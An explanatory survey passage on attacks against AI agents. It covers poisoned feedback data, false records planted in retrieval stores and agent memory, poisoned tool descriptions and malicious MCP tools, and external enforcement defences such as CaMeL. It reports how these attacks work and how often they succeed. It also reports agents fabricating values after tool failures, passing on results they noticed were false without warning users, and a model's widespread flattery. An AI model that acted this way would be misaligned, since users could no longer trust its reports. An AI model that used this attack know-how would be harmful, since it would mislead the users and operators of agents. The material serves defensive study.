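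All the attacks described here took place in laboratories, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Nobody knows how many votes an attacker would need against a commercial provider, partly because that depends on whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more. Hillel and colleagues found that the number mattered, but they used no more than about 10,000 clean examples. Rando and Tramèr's results under PPO suggested that the share mattered.

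### Defences and their measured effect

Clean training at a later stage has the best experimental support. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned only the fine-tuning data, clean preference training by either method reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. They warn that the backdoor is still present but inactive, since poison in the later stage can bring it back. However, a command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived clean preference training, perhaps because that training gave the model practice in refusing harmful requests but not in choosing commands.

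Separating the people who write prompts from the people who judge responses would address the weakness that both annotator and user attacks rely on. Rando and Tramèr suggest this for annotators, and Meta's process does something similar with user conversations, but neither group measured its effect on an attack. Having several people label each comparison should help too. If 5% of annotators are dishonest and the developer assigns three at random to each pair, dishonest annotators form a majority on only 0.7% of pairs, and they can't change the other labels as long as the honest annotators agree. That is far below the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed under PPO, though still above the 0.5% that corrupted their reward model. Nie and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between reward models trained on unanimous labels and those trained on one label per pair. Developers therefore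 have little reason to pay for extra labels unless they expect deliberate mislabelling.

There is less evidence that monitoring works. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes watching for bursts of ratings, suspiciously regular timing and sudden shifts within one region, but does not measure how many attacks this would catch. Meta did find a useful warning sign of over-optimised rewards in the win rates its reward models predicted. One version of its model won 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations, and users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9% after release. Meta now aims to keep such win rates below 65%.

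This kind of comparison can reveal a broad change in behaviour, but a narrow attack may leave average scores unchanged. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, general test scores hardly moved. OpenAI's release tests missed even the widespread flattery in GPT-4o because none of them measured it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of good results with users.

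## False records in retrieval stores and agent memory

Many agents look things up as they work, in a company's documents or in notes from earlier sessions. Anyone who can add a false record there can mislead the agent without any training, whereas corrupted feedback changes an agent only after its developer trains on it. Like the forged airline email, the record doesn't need to contain a command, but it can keep misleading people for months.

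### How a store finds a record

The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software first converts every text in the store into a vector, a list of numbers, using a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the software converts that too, and fetches the $k$ texts whose vectors are closest to it. It puts those texts into the context, and the language model treats them as evidence for its answer. If all vectors have length 1, a common measure of closeness is

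$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \sum_i q_i d_i$$

where $q$ is the question's vector and $d$ is the document's. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. An employee asks the finance assistant who can approve a travel refund, and the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6). An attacker has put a false rule into the store in two places.

| Record in the store | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
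| Genuine refund policy: department heads approve refunds | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Planted travel note: any colleague can approve refunds | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Genuine guide to booking trains | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Planted parking notice containing the same false rule | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

If $k$ is 2, the software fetches the genuine policy and the planted travel note. The parking notice has no effect, however convincing it is, because the model never reads it. The travel note still has to compete with the policy, and the attack works only if the model believes the note. So the attacker's chance of success is

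$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{fetched}) \times P(\text{believed} \mid \text{fetched})$$

If the software fetches a false record 80% of the time, and the model treats it as true in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. Neither step requires the record to contain a command. The software fetches a false note about refunds because it matches a question about refunds, and it is reasonable for the model to treat the note as true because the company's documents also contain the real rules.

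### PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested this on three public text collections. For each collection, they picked 100 questions, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five texts supporting it. The attacker could neither read the store nor query the model. For comparison, they planted texts containing an instruction to give the wrong answer. The table shows how often PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, gave the wrong answer.

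| Collection | Genuine texts | Success with false facts | Success with planted commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 71% |

The false facts succeeded more often than the commands, partly because the software fetched them more often. On HotpotQA, where it fetched nearly all the planted texts of both kinds, the gap in success rates was only six percentage points. Other comparisons confirm that an attacker needs a text that the software will fetch and that supports the wrong answer. When planted texts matched the questions closely but didn't support the wrong answer, the software fetched almost all of them, but they succeeded at most 6% of the time.

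A large store offered little protection because a planted text competes only with texts about the same question. The number of texts fetched mattered more. The software fetched five texts per question and the attacker had planted five, so nearly all the fetched texts were planted. When Zou and colleagues fetched more than five, the results included more genuine texts and the attack succeeded less often. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when the fetched texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer.

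Agents also look up examples of how they handled similar tasks. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted false examples, which contain a wrong action but no command. They added 20 to a driving agent's 23,000 examples, 4 to a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages and 2 to a healthcare agent's 700 records. The attack requires more access than PoisonedRAG, because the attacker must write directly to the store and get a trigger phrase into the user's request. When the trigger was present, the agents retrieved only planted examples in 81.2% of tests, and 62.6% of tests ended in the harm the attacker wanted.

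The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. The 80% figure matches the rate at which poisoned records were retrieved, not the rate of harm, and 2 poisoned records in a store of 700 is nearly 0.3%. Even the 62.6% figure for harm may be too high. In one set of tests, a healthcare agent running Llama 3 took the attacker's chosen action after only 21.5% of successful retrievals, yet 65.6% of tests counted as harmful. Some of those failures may have been unrelated to the attack, and Chen and colleagues give no comparable rate for a clean store.

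### When the agent writes its own records

People write the documents in a company's store, but an agent with long-term memory writes many of its records itself. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle in two steps:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Before session $t$, the software searches the memory $M_{t-1}$ for records relevant to the user's request $x_t$ and adds the results, $c_t$, to the context. After the session, it updates the memory from $\tau_t$, the log of everything that happened. That log includes the web pages and emails the agent read, so a stranger's words can end up in memory even though the stranger has no access to the memory.

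Suppose the email assistant reads the forged airline email and saves a note that the flight leaves at nine. A week later, the user asks when to set off for the airport. The email is no longer in the context, and the note looks like a fact the assistant has already established. In terms of contextual integrity, the information about the sender has been lost. A filter on incoming mail could have caught the email in the first session, but in the second session there is no incoming email for it to check.

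Users who share an agent's memory can also attack each other through it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack on agents whose users all share one memory. An ordinary user sends queries that cause the agent to save misleading records, which it later consults when another user asks a related question. The paper tested MINJA on a shopping agent, a healthcare agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended faulty reasoning for the agent to save, and the agent repeated that reasoning in response to 76.8% of the victims' later queries. In one healthcare test, the agent answered questions about one patient with another patient's data in 57.0% of cases.

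MINJA is only partly free of instructions. The attacker's queries steer the agent, but they are meant to leave behind false records that pair a normal question with a wrong way of answering it. An agent that reads such a record while helping the victim follows it as an example rather than as an instruction.

### How much existing records protect

Dong and colleagues found that ordinary use could weaken the attack. In one healthcare database, its success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100. It stayed above 80% in the other database and the web shop.

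Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the healthcare attack on two small, older models and found a much larger effect. When the memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the victim, the rates fell to 6.67% and zero. The planted text mixed a false claim with an instruction.

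Sunil and colleagues infer that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack. PoisonedRAG suggests otherwise, because its stores held millions of texts and five planted ones were enough. Protection depends on how many genuine records are close to the question. The test by Sunil and colleagues was also narrow, with one pair of patients, one question and two attack queries, whereas Dong and colleagues used 15 attack queries in their healthcare tests.

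Fetching more records can weaken or strengthen an attack, depending on where the planted records rank. In PoisonedRAG, the planted texts were at the top of the list, so fetching more added genuine texts and reduced the attack's success. In the healthcare test by Sunil and colleagues, the genuine records came first, and fetching more let the planted ones in. Raising the number of records from three to ten increased the attack's success from 6% to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and from zero to 27% on Llama.

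### Stored instructions

Some of the most alarming results on memory involve stored commands, which are a delayed form of prompt injection. In *From Storage to Steering* (March 2026), Xu, Zhu and colleagues described "memory control flow attacks", in which a stored instruction changes which tools an agent uses, or in what order. They took 36 tools from each of two popular kits for building agents and gave each tool a safe and a risky version. They then put an instruction favouring the risky version into memory, cleared the conversation, and gave the agent an ordinary task.

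With a planted record, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the risky tool in 97% to 100% of trials. A stored instruction to change the order of steps, such as by skipping an audit before a transfer, worked in 53% to 69% of trials. With no planted record, or a harmless one, the models did neither. The effect lasted for more than 30 rounds, and labelling the risky tool as harmful barely reduced it.

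Yang and colleagues also planted instructions, but they made the attack harder. Their attacker could only add text to one tool result. For the attack to work, the agent's memory system had to save that text and retrieve it in later tasks, and the agent had to act on it. They tested GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, with five memory systems. In the most realistic version, each memory already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation.

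| Memory system | Planted text saved | Fetched in later tasks | Acted on when fetched | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 29.0% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 12.0% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

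The third and fourth columns give the two factors in the formula for success, and the fifth gives their product. Four of the systems saved nearly everything the attacker planted, so any protection came after the records were saved. The success rates are far below those in Xu and colleagues' study, probably because most of that study's tests had no competing records in memory. But adding 100 harmless records there lowered success only to between 92% and 100%, so competition isn't the whole explanation. The risk can be serious even when the success rate per task is low. With Memora, the attacker got at least one harmful action in 45% of runs.

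The 1,227 cases in *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) include instructions, false facts, false preferences and false reports about the state of a task. Without a defence, ten models gave the attacker's intended response 62.6% of the time on average. GPT-5 had the highest rate, 66.9%, so newer models were not reliably safer. These figures pool all four kinds of record and don't give a separate rate for attacks without instructions.

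All these rates come from test systems, but there are also reports from outside the laboratory. Yang and colleagues cite one from February 2026 in which Microsoft's security researchers describe the manipulation of AI memory for profit, which they call "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

### Checking records before the agent saves them

Gao and colleagues compared defences on the same cases and reported how each affected accuracy without an attack. They also distinguished three forms of attack: one harmful record, several records that are harmless until the agent reads them together, and a record that stays dormant until a particular subject comes up. The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's response.

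| Defence | All attacks | One record | Several records | Dormant record | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Favouring reliable sources when fetching | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| PromptGuard | 27.7% | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 93.3% |
| Checking consistency before saving | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| A model that judges each record before saving | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
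| Source, consistency and anomaly checks combined | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

Cross-checking a new record against existing ones worked well against a single false record and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. It worked less well against the other two forms because each record looks acceptable when the agent saves it. The loss of accuracy may also be larger in real use than in the table. The tests without an attack only leave out the planted record. They don't include real changes, such as a user moving house or changing banks, which also contradict the old records.

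Dong and colleagues found a larger drawback when they asked GPT-4o to screen queries for the MINJA attack. A prompt written for the healthcare attack caught 131 of 135 malicious queries in one healthcare database but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 123 of the healthcare queries and 53 of the shopping queries, but it also wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries in the same healthcare database.

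Trust scoring can reject harmless records and accept malicious ones. Sunil and colleagues had a model score each record for trustworthiness before saving it. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate records, including harmless ones, which left the agent with no useful memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it saved 82 of 151 records and gave all 82 the maximum score, although 54 of them were malicious.

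### Source labels and write permissions

A source label can show the model how much authority a record has, but it helps only if the model follows it. Xu and colleagues stored developers' rules separately from users' preferences, but the attack still succeeded 50% to 100% of the time. When they also told the model that the rules always take priority, the attack's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 3% with one software kit but only to 58% with the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose the risky tool in 64% and 100% of trials with the two kits.

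Restricting who can write to memory doesn't depend on the model's judgement. MINJA needs a shared memory, so giving each user a separate one would stop it unless the attacker took over the victim's account. But users would then lose the benefit of each other's records, which is why the healthcare agent shared them. Separate memories also don't keep out a stranger's text that arrives through the user's own mailbox. A developer could forbid the agent to save anything from outside content, but then it wouldn't remember genuine flight numbers either. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds this conflict in memory design generally, since saving and fetching more helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend lists of approved sources and isolated memories, but don't measure the drawbacks of either.

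### Expiry and deletion

Expiry limits how long a false record can do harm, but it also makes the agent forget true ones. There is little evidence that it works. Sunil and colleagues lowered each record's trust score with age, but the 54 malicious records had just received the maximum score, so the filter would have let all of them through. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can also plant a record just before the victim uses the agent.

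Deleting planted records works well if someone can find them. When Gao and colleagues removed them from what the agent had fetched, 89% to 96% of its corrupted responses became correct, depending on the form of attack. Telling the agent about the mistake is much less effective. In Xu and colleagues' tests, agents given a written correction went back to the risky tool in every trial because the planted record was still in memory.

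Deleting the original record may not be enough, because an agent that acts on it can save a new record of what it did. Yang and colleagues tested A-MEM with an empty starting memory. In about 40% of the later tasks where the system fetched planted content, that content included at least one of these new records. To remove them as well, the software would have to store with each new record a list of the older records the agent had read when writing it.

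## Tools that return false results or act maliciously

A false record in memory affects an agent only when the agent looks it up. A tool can supply false information every time the agent calls it, and its code can also read files or send messages. An attacker may control the whole tool or only the data that a legitimate tool reads.

### The parts of a tool

*MalTool* describes a tool as a name and description, an interface for arguments, a format for results, and the code that performs the task. When the email assistant sends mail, the arguments are the recipient's address and the text, and the result is a confirmation. Each part of a tool gives an attacker a different kind of influence.

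| Part | How it relates to the model | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Software copies it into the prompt | Hide a command in it, or word it so that the agent prefers this tool |
| Arguments | The model writes them | Redirect a legitimate action, for example to another recipient or file |
| Code | The model normally never reads it | Do whatever the agent's account on the computer allows |
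| Result | Software adds it to the context after the call | Give the agent false data or a command |

A tool's supplier writes its description and code, and therefore controls what it returns. The supplier's program also receives the arguments the model writes, so a translation tool gets a copy of every document the agent sends for translation. But a seller who posts a false price online controls only a result. The tool that fetches the price may be working correctly, so inspecting it might reveal nothing wrong.

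### A purchase based on a false price

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy a pair of headphones from the cheaper of two shops. Shop A charges $100 and shop B charges $90, but the agent's price tool returns $80 for shop A. The agent buys from A, which is the right choice on the evidence it has, and the user overpays by $10. Calling the tool again would return the same $80. The agent could catch the error by comparing the tool's price with the $100 total at A's checkout before paying.

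*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested whether agents make a similar comparison. The researchers raised the checkout total in a mock online shop by 20% but left the individual prices unchanged. Five agents, running on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each attempted 45 purchases. With only a general warning that websites might be untrustworthy, they paid the inflated total in every run that reached the checkout. When told to check that the prices added up and to stop if they didn't, the agents still paid in 75% to 100% of such runs, depending on the model. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus are the least certain, because those agents completed at most 26% of their purchases.

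The same rules worked much better when the researchers slipped an unwanted item into the cart. The share of runs in which an agent paid for it fell from 100% to between 11% and 27%. The difference may be because an extra item is visible in a list, whereas finding a wrong total takes arithmetic. GPT-5.1 missed every total that was 20% too high but caught some that were 50% or 100% too high.

Many web agents work from screenshots, so a false figure can reach them as part of an image. The agents in the main test received a screenshot and the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the screenshot alone, it again paid every inflated total. Screenshots can also leave out evidence. In another test, the researchers changed the address behind a link, which altered the accessibility tree but not the visible page. With the general warning, all five agents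 followed the link every time, although they had the tree. The tests didn't cover pixel changes too small for a person to notice.

Sellers can also influence an agent without misstating a price. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a shopping agent that the user has told to favour cheaper goods. Text in product descriptions and search results gradually shifts the agent's attention from price to other considerations, such as brand. The attack also uses text that redefines the agent's task or overrides the user's preferences, so its success can't be attributed to slanted product information alone.

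### Experiments that change only the result

To measure the effect of false data, an experiment must change only what the tool returns, not the user's request or the tool's description. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 models and three kinds of tool in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They measured how often the false content appeared in the agent's final answer, and also calculated this rate for just the questions that the model had answered correctly without a tool.

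| Tool | Change to the result | False content adopted | Adopted when the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible wrong answer replaced the right one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| A second model that summarises documents | A false claim replaced a main finding | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| A program that runs calculations | Numbers were wrong by a factor of up to two, sometimes with the sign reversed | 35.5% | 33.5% |

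The last column is more worrying because it shows that the agents often gave up correct answers. An agent has good reason to use what it finds on the web when it doesn't already know the fact, but these agents did. Even absurd search results, such as a number in place of a politician's name, ended up in 12.6% of answers. The researchers also ran part of the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the plausible wrong answer about half the time, and in 33% to 40% of cases where they had known the right one.

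Models seem to give special weight to computed results. When six models received false calculations from a tool, they adopted 40.2% of them, compared with 1.8% when the user supplied the same figures. The two conditions also differed in which tools the models could use, so whether the figures came from a tool or the user may not explain the whole difference.

False results from data analysis tools have a similar effect. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents questions about small tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. Software between the agent and its tool then altered the result, for example by attaching the correct amount to the wrong store. The tables stayed intact, and the altered results contained no commands. Over 118 tasks, agents built with three popular software kits succeeded 92% to 99% of the time with true results. With false results, success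 fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. Most of the tables had only a handful of rows, so the agents could easily have checked the results against them.

A false balance can do more damage than a false price, because the agent may act on it repeatedly. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replayed a month of American share prices to trading agents that started with $5,000. One agent, which followed a fixed procedure, kept receiving false reports that it held a certain share. It kept selling shares it didn't own, which the simulation allowed as short selling, and lost 61% of its money as prices rose. Without interference, it gained 0.9%. Another agent kept reading that it held none of a share, so it kept buying more. It made 9.8% instead of 7.8%, but only because the share went up. One month of trading is too little to estimate average losses from, but it shows how an agent can follow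 its normal strategy into an extreme position. A coding agent could similarly release broken software if a tool wrongly reported that every test had passed.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents that kept receiving misleading tool results could perform worse than the same agents given no evidence about the task. Comparing only how agents perform with true and false results would not reveal this.

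Google DeepMind's taxonomy of threats, *AI Agent Traps* by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, covers such attacks under "semantic manipulation traps", defined as content that corrupts an agent's reasoning and its internal checks. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, the taxonomy has six categories of trap, which target perception, reasoning, memory, action, groups of agents and the human supervisor. Franklin wrote that documented demonstrations exist for every category. The taxonomy helps developers find which parts of an agent need protection, but it doesn't separate false data from injected commands, since either could target an agent's reasoning.

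### How often agents check a result

In Tao and Yin's tests, agents that received a false result looked for fresh evidence in 67% of runs when the tool returned outdated information about the data, but in only 17% to 21% when it returned a wrong total, ranking or label. With one software kit, GPT-5.4-mini adopted a false numerical result without any check in 79% of the runs where it received one, compared with 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

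An agent that can check a tool's results may not do so. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 mathematics problems and corrupted at most one tool result in each attempt. In one version of the test, the agent could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result, but did so in only 7 of 54 attempts. In another, it could verify the result by a different mathematical method, and did so in 19 of 55. Agents sometimes checked in other ways, such as repeating the calculation. When they didn't check at all, they got 35% to 43% of the answers right.

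When the agents had to reconsider every answer before submitting it, all 55 attempts were correct. Without that step, the two models had scored 72.4% and 81.5%. This is encouraging, but the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, and 11 of the 55 agents just repeated the corrupted call. Because the corruption happened only once, the second call returned the right answer. A malicious tool could return the same false answer each time.

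Tao and Yin found the same difference between an isolated error and a persistent one. When the software corrupted only one result, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 89% of tasks with one attempt and in all of them when it ran the whole task twice and kept the second answer. Telling it to verify its first answer gave no clear advantage over running the task again. In a separate test on 24 tasks, agents recovered almost every time when their second look at the data returned true results, and never when it returned false ones. As with the refund approvals, the value of a check depends on the accuracy of its source. In the first of these experiments, the second attempt raised the average run time from 17 seconds to 36.

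Agents often notice a problem with a tool's result and still pass the false answer on. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models adopted a false calculation. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of these runs and included the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user. Probes trained on three models' hidden states also distinguished true from false calculation results almost perfectly, so a model can contain the information it needs without acting on it, as with role tags.

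Instructing models to verify conflicting results helped only a little. It reduced adoption of false results from 75.4% to 70.0% in the search test and from 40.2% to 30.4% in the calculation test, with almost no loss of accuracy when results were true. Telling models to compare results with their existing knowledge reduced adoption in the search test further, to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy with true results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Labelling search results as unreliable reduced adoption to 70.3%.

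A verification tool can give false confidence if it checks the wrong thing. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a wellness assistant had to reconcile heart-rate peaks with location data that contained a physical impossibility. None of the eleven models challenged it. Some ran a verification tool that compared only the records' times, then reported the findings with full confidence.

Agents handle a tool failure much better when the tool's response signals it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the response signalled the failure, and agents that received a clear signal reported the failure honestly. Developers can add these signals to legitimate tools, but an attacker who returns a false price won't include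 one.

An external monitor can help with accidental faults. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested one that compares an agent's claims with the structured output of its tools and tells the agent to correct any mismatch. The monitor reduced confident false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. It can't detect the error when an agent accurately repeats tool output that is false but looks complete.

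### Tool descriptions and the Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A developer runs a server that publishes each tool's name, description and argument format. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the definitions from all the connected servers enter the system prompt before the agent handles a request. A command in one tool's description therefore reaches the model even if the agent never calls that tool.

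The security firm Invariant Labs described this attack in April 2025 and called it tool poisoning. A user who installs a tool may see only its name or a short summary, while the model reads the full description. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this disclosure alongside reports of "rug pulls", in which a supplier changes a tool after users have come to trust it. Under the protocol's specification, developers should treat a tool's claims about itself as untrusted.

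Attackers can also write a tool description that contains no commands but makes the tool more attractive. It may promise better results or copy the description of a tool that people already trust. A filter for injected instructions would not detect such a description. A model that ignored every command in a description would still be vulnerable, because it has to use descriptions to decide which tool fits the task.

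Copied descriptions show the problem most clearly. If $k$ impostors use exactly the same description as the original tool, software that chooses by description alone picks the original with probability

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With eight impostors, the chance of choosing the genuine tool is about 11%. Reading the text more carefully can't improve these odds, because the text is identical. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which attackers kept adapting the descriptions of competing tools. After ten rounds, the share of correct choices that the selection system could guarantee fell to about 20%.

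The attacker may only want the agent to choose their tool, for example if the tool charges for each call. Getting the tool chosen can also be a step towards another attack, since its code runs and its results reach the agent only when the agent calls it. In November 2026, Dai and colleagues reported that changing only a tool's description can make an agent call the tool with arguments chosen by the attacker, and that existing filters mostly fail to detect this.

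### Harm done by a tool's code

In February 2026, *MalTool* examined tools whose own code is malicious. The user has to install the tool and the agent has to choose it, but after that the attacker doesn't need to deceive the model. The model can call the tool for a legitimate purpose, with correct arguments, and receive a correct result while the code does harm in the background.

A tool's program usually can't read the user's request or the rest of the conversation unless the model passes them as arguments. But it runs with the agent's access to the computer's files, which often include the agent's memory, its reference documents, and the passwords and keys it uses for other services. *MalTool* lists 13 harmful behaviours. Some copy private data or misuse stored credentials, others delete files or plant false records, and the rest make the system unusable, for instance by encrypting files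 or using up its computing power.

Writing such programs no longer takes much skill. The researchers used coding models to generate 1,300 malicious tools and to add harmful functions to 5,727 real ones, and the models' safety training didn't prevent this. A successful tool cost one to four cents on average with the four commercial models they priced. An attacker still has to persuade people to install the tool, but public collections are large and growing. One held more than 20,000 tools about a year after it opened, and another gathered over 934,000 within months.

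In September 2025, the security firm Koi Security reported that an update to postmark-mcp, a package that lets agents send email, had begun copying every outgoing message to an address controlled by the package's developer. The fifteen earlier versions were harmless. Messages still went out as usual after the update, so the copying was not apparent to the agent or its user.

In February 2026, Koi Security found that 341 of the 2,857 skills it examined on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, were malicious (about 12%). A skill is a bundle of instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a task. Most of the malicious skills contained instructions telling users to install a supposed prerequisite that was really malware, so the attack deceived people as well as misusing the agent's software. The malicious share of installed skills may be different, since users may have downloaded some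 skills far more often than others.

### Scanning, signing and version pinning

Marketplaces can scan tools before offering them. Some scanners check a tool's description for hidden commands, so they miss harmful code in a tool whose description contains none. Others analyse the tool's code, or run it in isolation and monitor its behaviour. *MalTool* tested general malware detectors, such as VirusTotal, and scanners built for agent tools, including one from Cisco. These detectors and scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones, so a marketplace couldn't fix the problem just by making them stricter.

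Many tools are hard to scan because they run on the supplier's server, where nobody else can read the code. Running a tool in isolation reveals only what it does during the test. In one experiment by Yan and colleagues, a fake MCP server behaved normally until a set date, so a test before then would have found nothing. It then began returning false share prices, and on the first day of false data the trading agent spent 78% of its cash on shares that seemed to have lost about 60% of their value.

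Signatures have much the same strengths and limits for tools as for model files. A signature would expose an impostor who copied a trusted tool's description, if the agent's software knew which signer to expect. Signing wouldn't have stopped the postmark-mcp update, because the package's developer released it.

Version pinning, which keeps one approved version in use until somebody chooses to update, would have protected users who had pinned one of the fifteen harmless versions. But a pinned tool's responses can still change. Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 public MCP servers over eleven weeks without changing the pinned versions, and seven began to give different responses, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. These changes weren't necessarily malicious. A pinned program may depend on an online service or other software that its version number doesn't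 cover. Developers can also pin a tool's description by storing a hash of it, but that detects only changes to the description.

Chen and colleagues propose checking a tool's behaviour directly. When a developer approves a tool, their system records its responses to a set of test inputs. Later, it repeats a secret selection of those inputs and compares the answers. In a test with eight impostors that shared the original's description, the system picked the original 95.6% of the time. When they added the check to a working agent, tasks that received corrupted tool data fell from 15 of 16 to 9. Two altered tools always passed because none of the stored inputs triggered the changed behaviour.

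The check needs honest answers recorded at the start, and it works only if the tool's responses change. It couldn't have detected the postmark-mcp update if the confirmations stayed the same. Catching that kind of theft requires monitoring or restricting where the program sends data.

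## Limits enforced outside the model

Ordinary software can restrict what an agent does even after an attacker has fooled the model. For example, a program that checks the recipient before the email assistant sends anything doesn't need to recognise a stranger's message as an attack, or even read it. Interest in this approach, called external enforcement, grew as adaptive attackers defeated one in-model defence after another. Narisetty and colleagues describe the harm an injected agent does as a failure of authorisation, unlike a chatbot's harmful text, which is a failure of content.

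### Permissions, monitors and labels

The main ideas date from the 1970s. In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder listed among their security principles least privilege, which means that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises an inbox, for example, doesn't need a tool for sending email. But removing unneeded tools is not always enough, because tools that are harmless on their own can do damage together. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a file assistant that can use only two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injected instruction could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Permissions therefore have to cover the arguments of a call as well as the choice of tool.

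A reference monitor is a program that checks every access against a policy. Anderson described the idea in a 1972 report for the US Air Force and set three requirements: the monitor must run on every access, be tamperproof, and be small enough for people to verify. In an agent, it would naturally sit between the model and the tools. A second language model that reviews the agent's actions would be too large for people to verify, and an injection might fool it too.

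Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything derived from that data. In the version used by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, one label can list the people who may read an item and another the people who could have written it. When software combines items $x$ and $y$, the labels of the result are

$$\text{readers}(xy) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

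$$\text{writers}(xy) = \text{writers}(x) \cup \text{writers}(y)$$

If Ann and Ben may read one email, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. If a stranger wrote either email, the stranger counts as a possible author of the summary. Narisetty and colleagues connect this to Biba's 1977 rule that a program that reads untrusted data loses the right to authorise trusted actions.

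### One email task in CaMeL

An ordinary agent reads the airline's email and then decides what to do next. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes its plan before it opens any email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as a concrete form of the "dual LLM" pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. One model, the planner, sees only the user's request. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs the planner's program and checks each tool call. For the itinerary task, the program might look like this:

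```
email  = find_latest_email("travel itinerary")
flight = ask_quarantined_model("What is the flight number?", email)
send_email(to=partner, body=flight)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the message under the name `email`, with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. The planner never receives the message. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the message and returns the flight number, which inherits the email's labels. The interpreter checks the policy before running the third line. The policy might allow the call even though the body is untrusted, because the partner's address came from the user's contacts.

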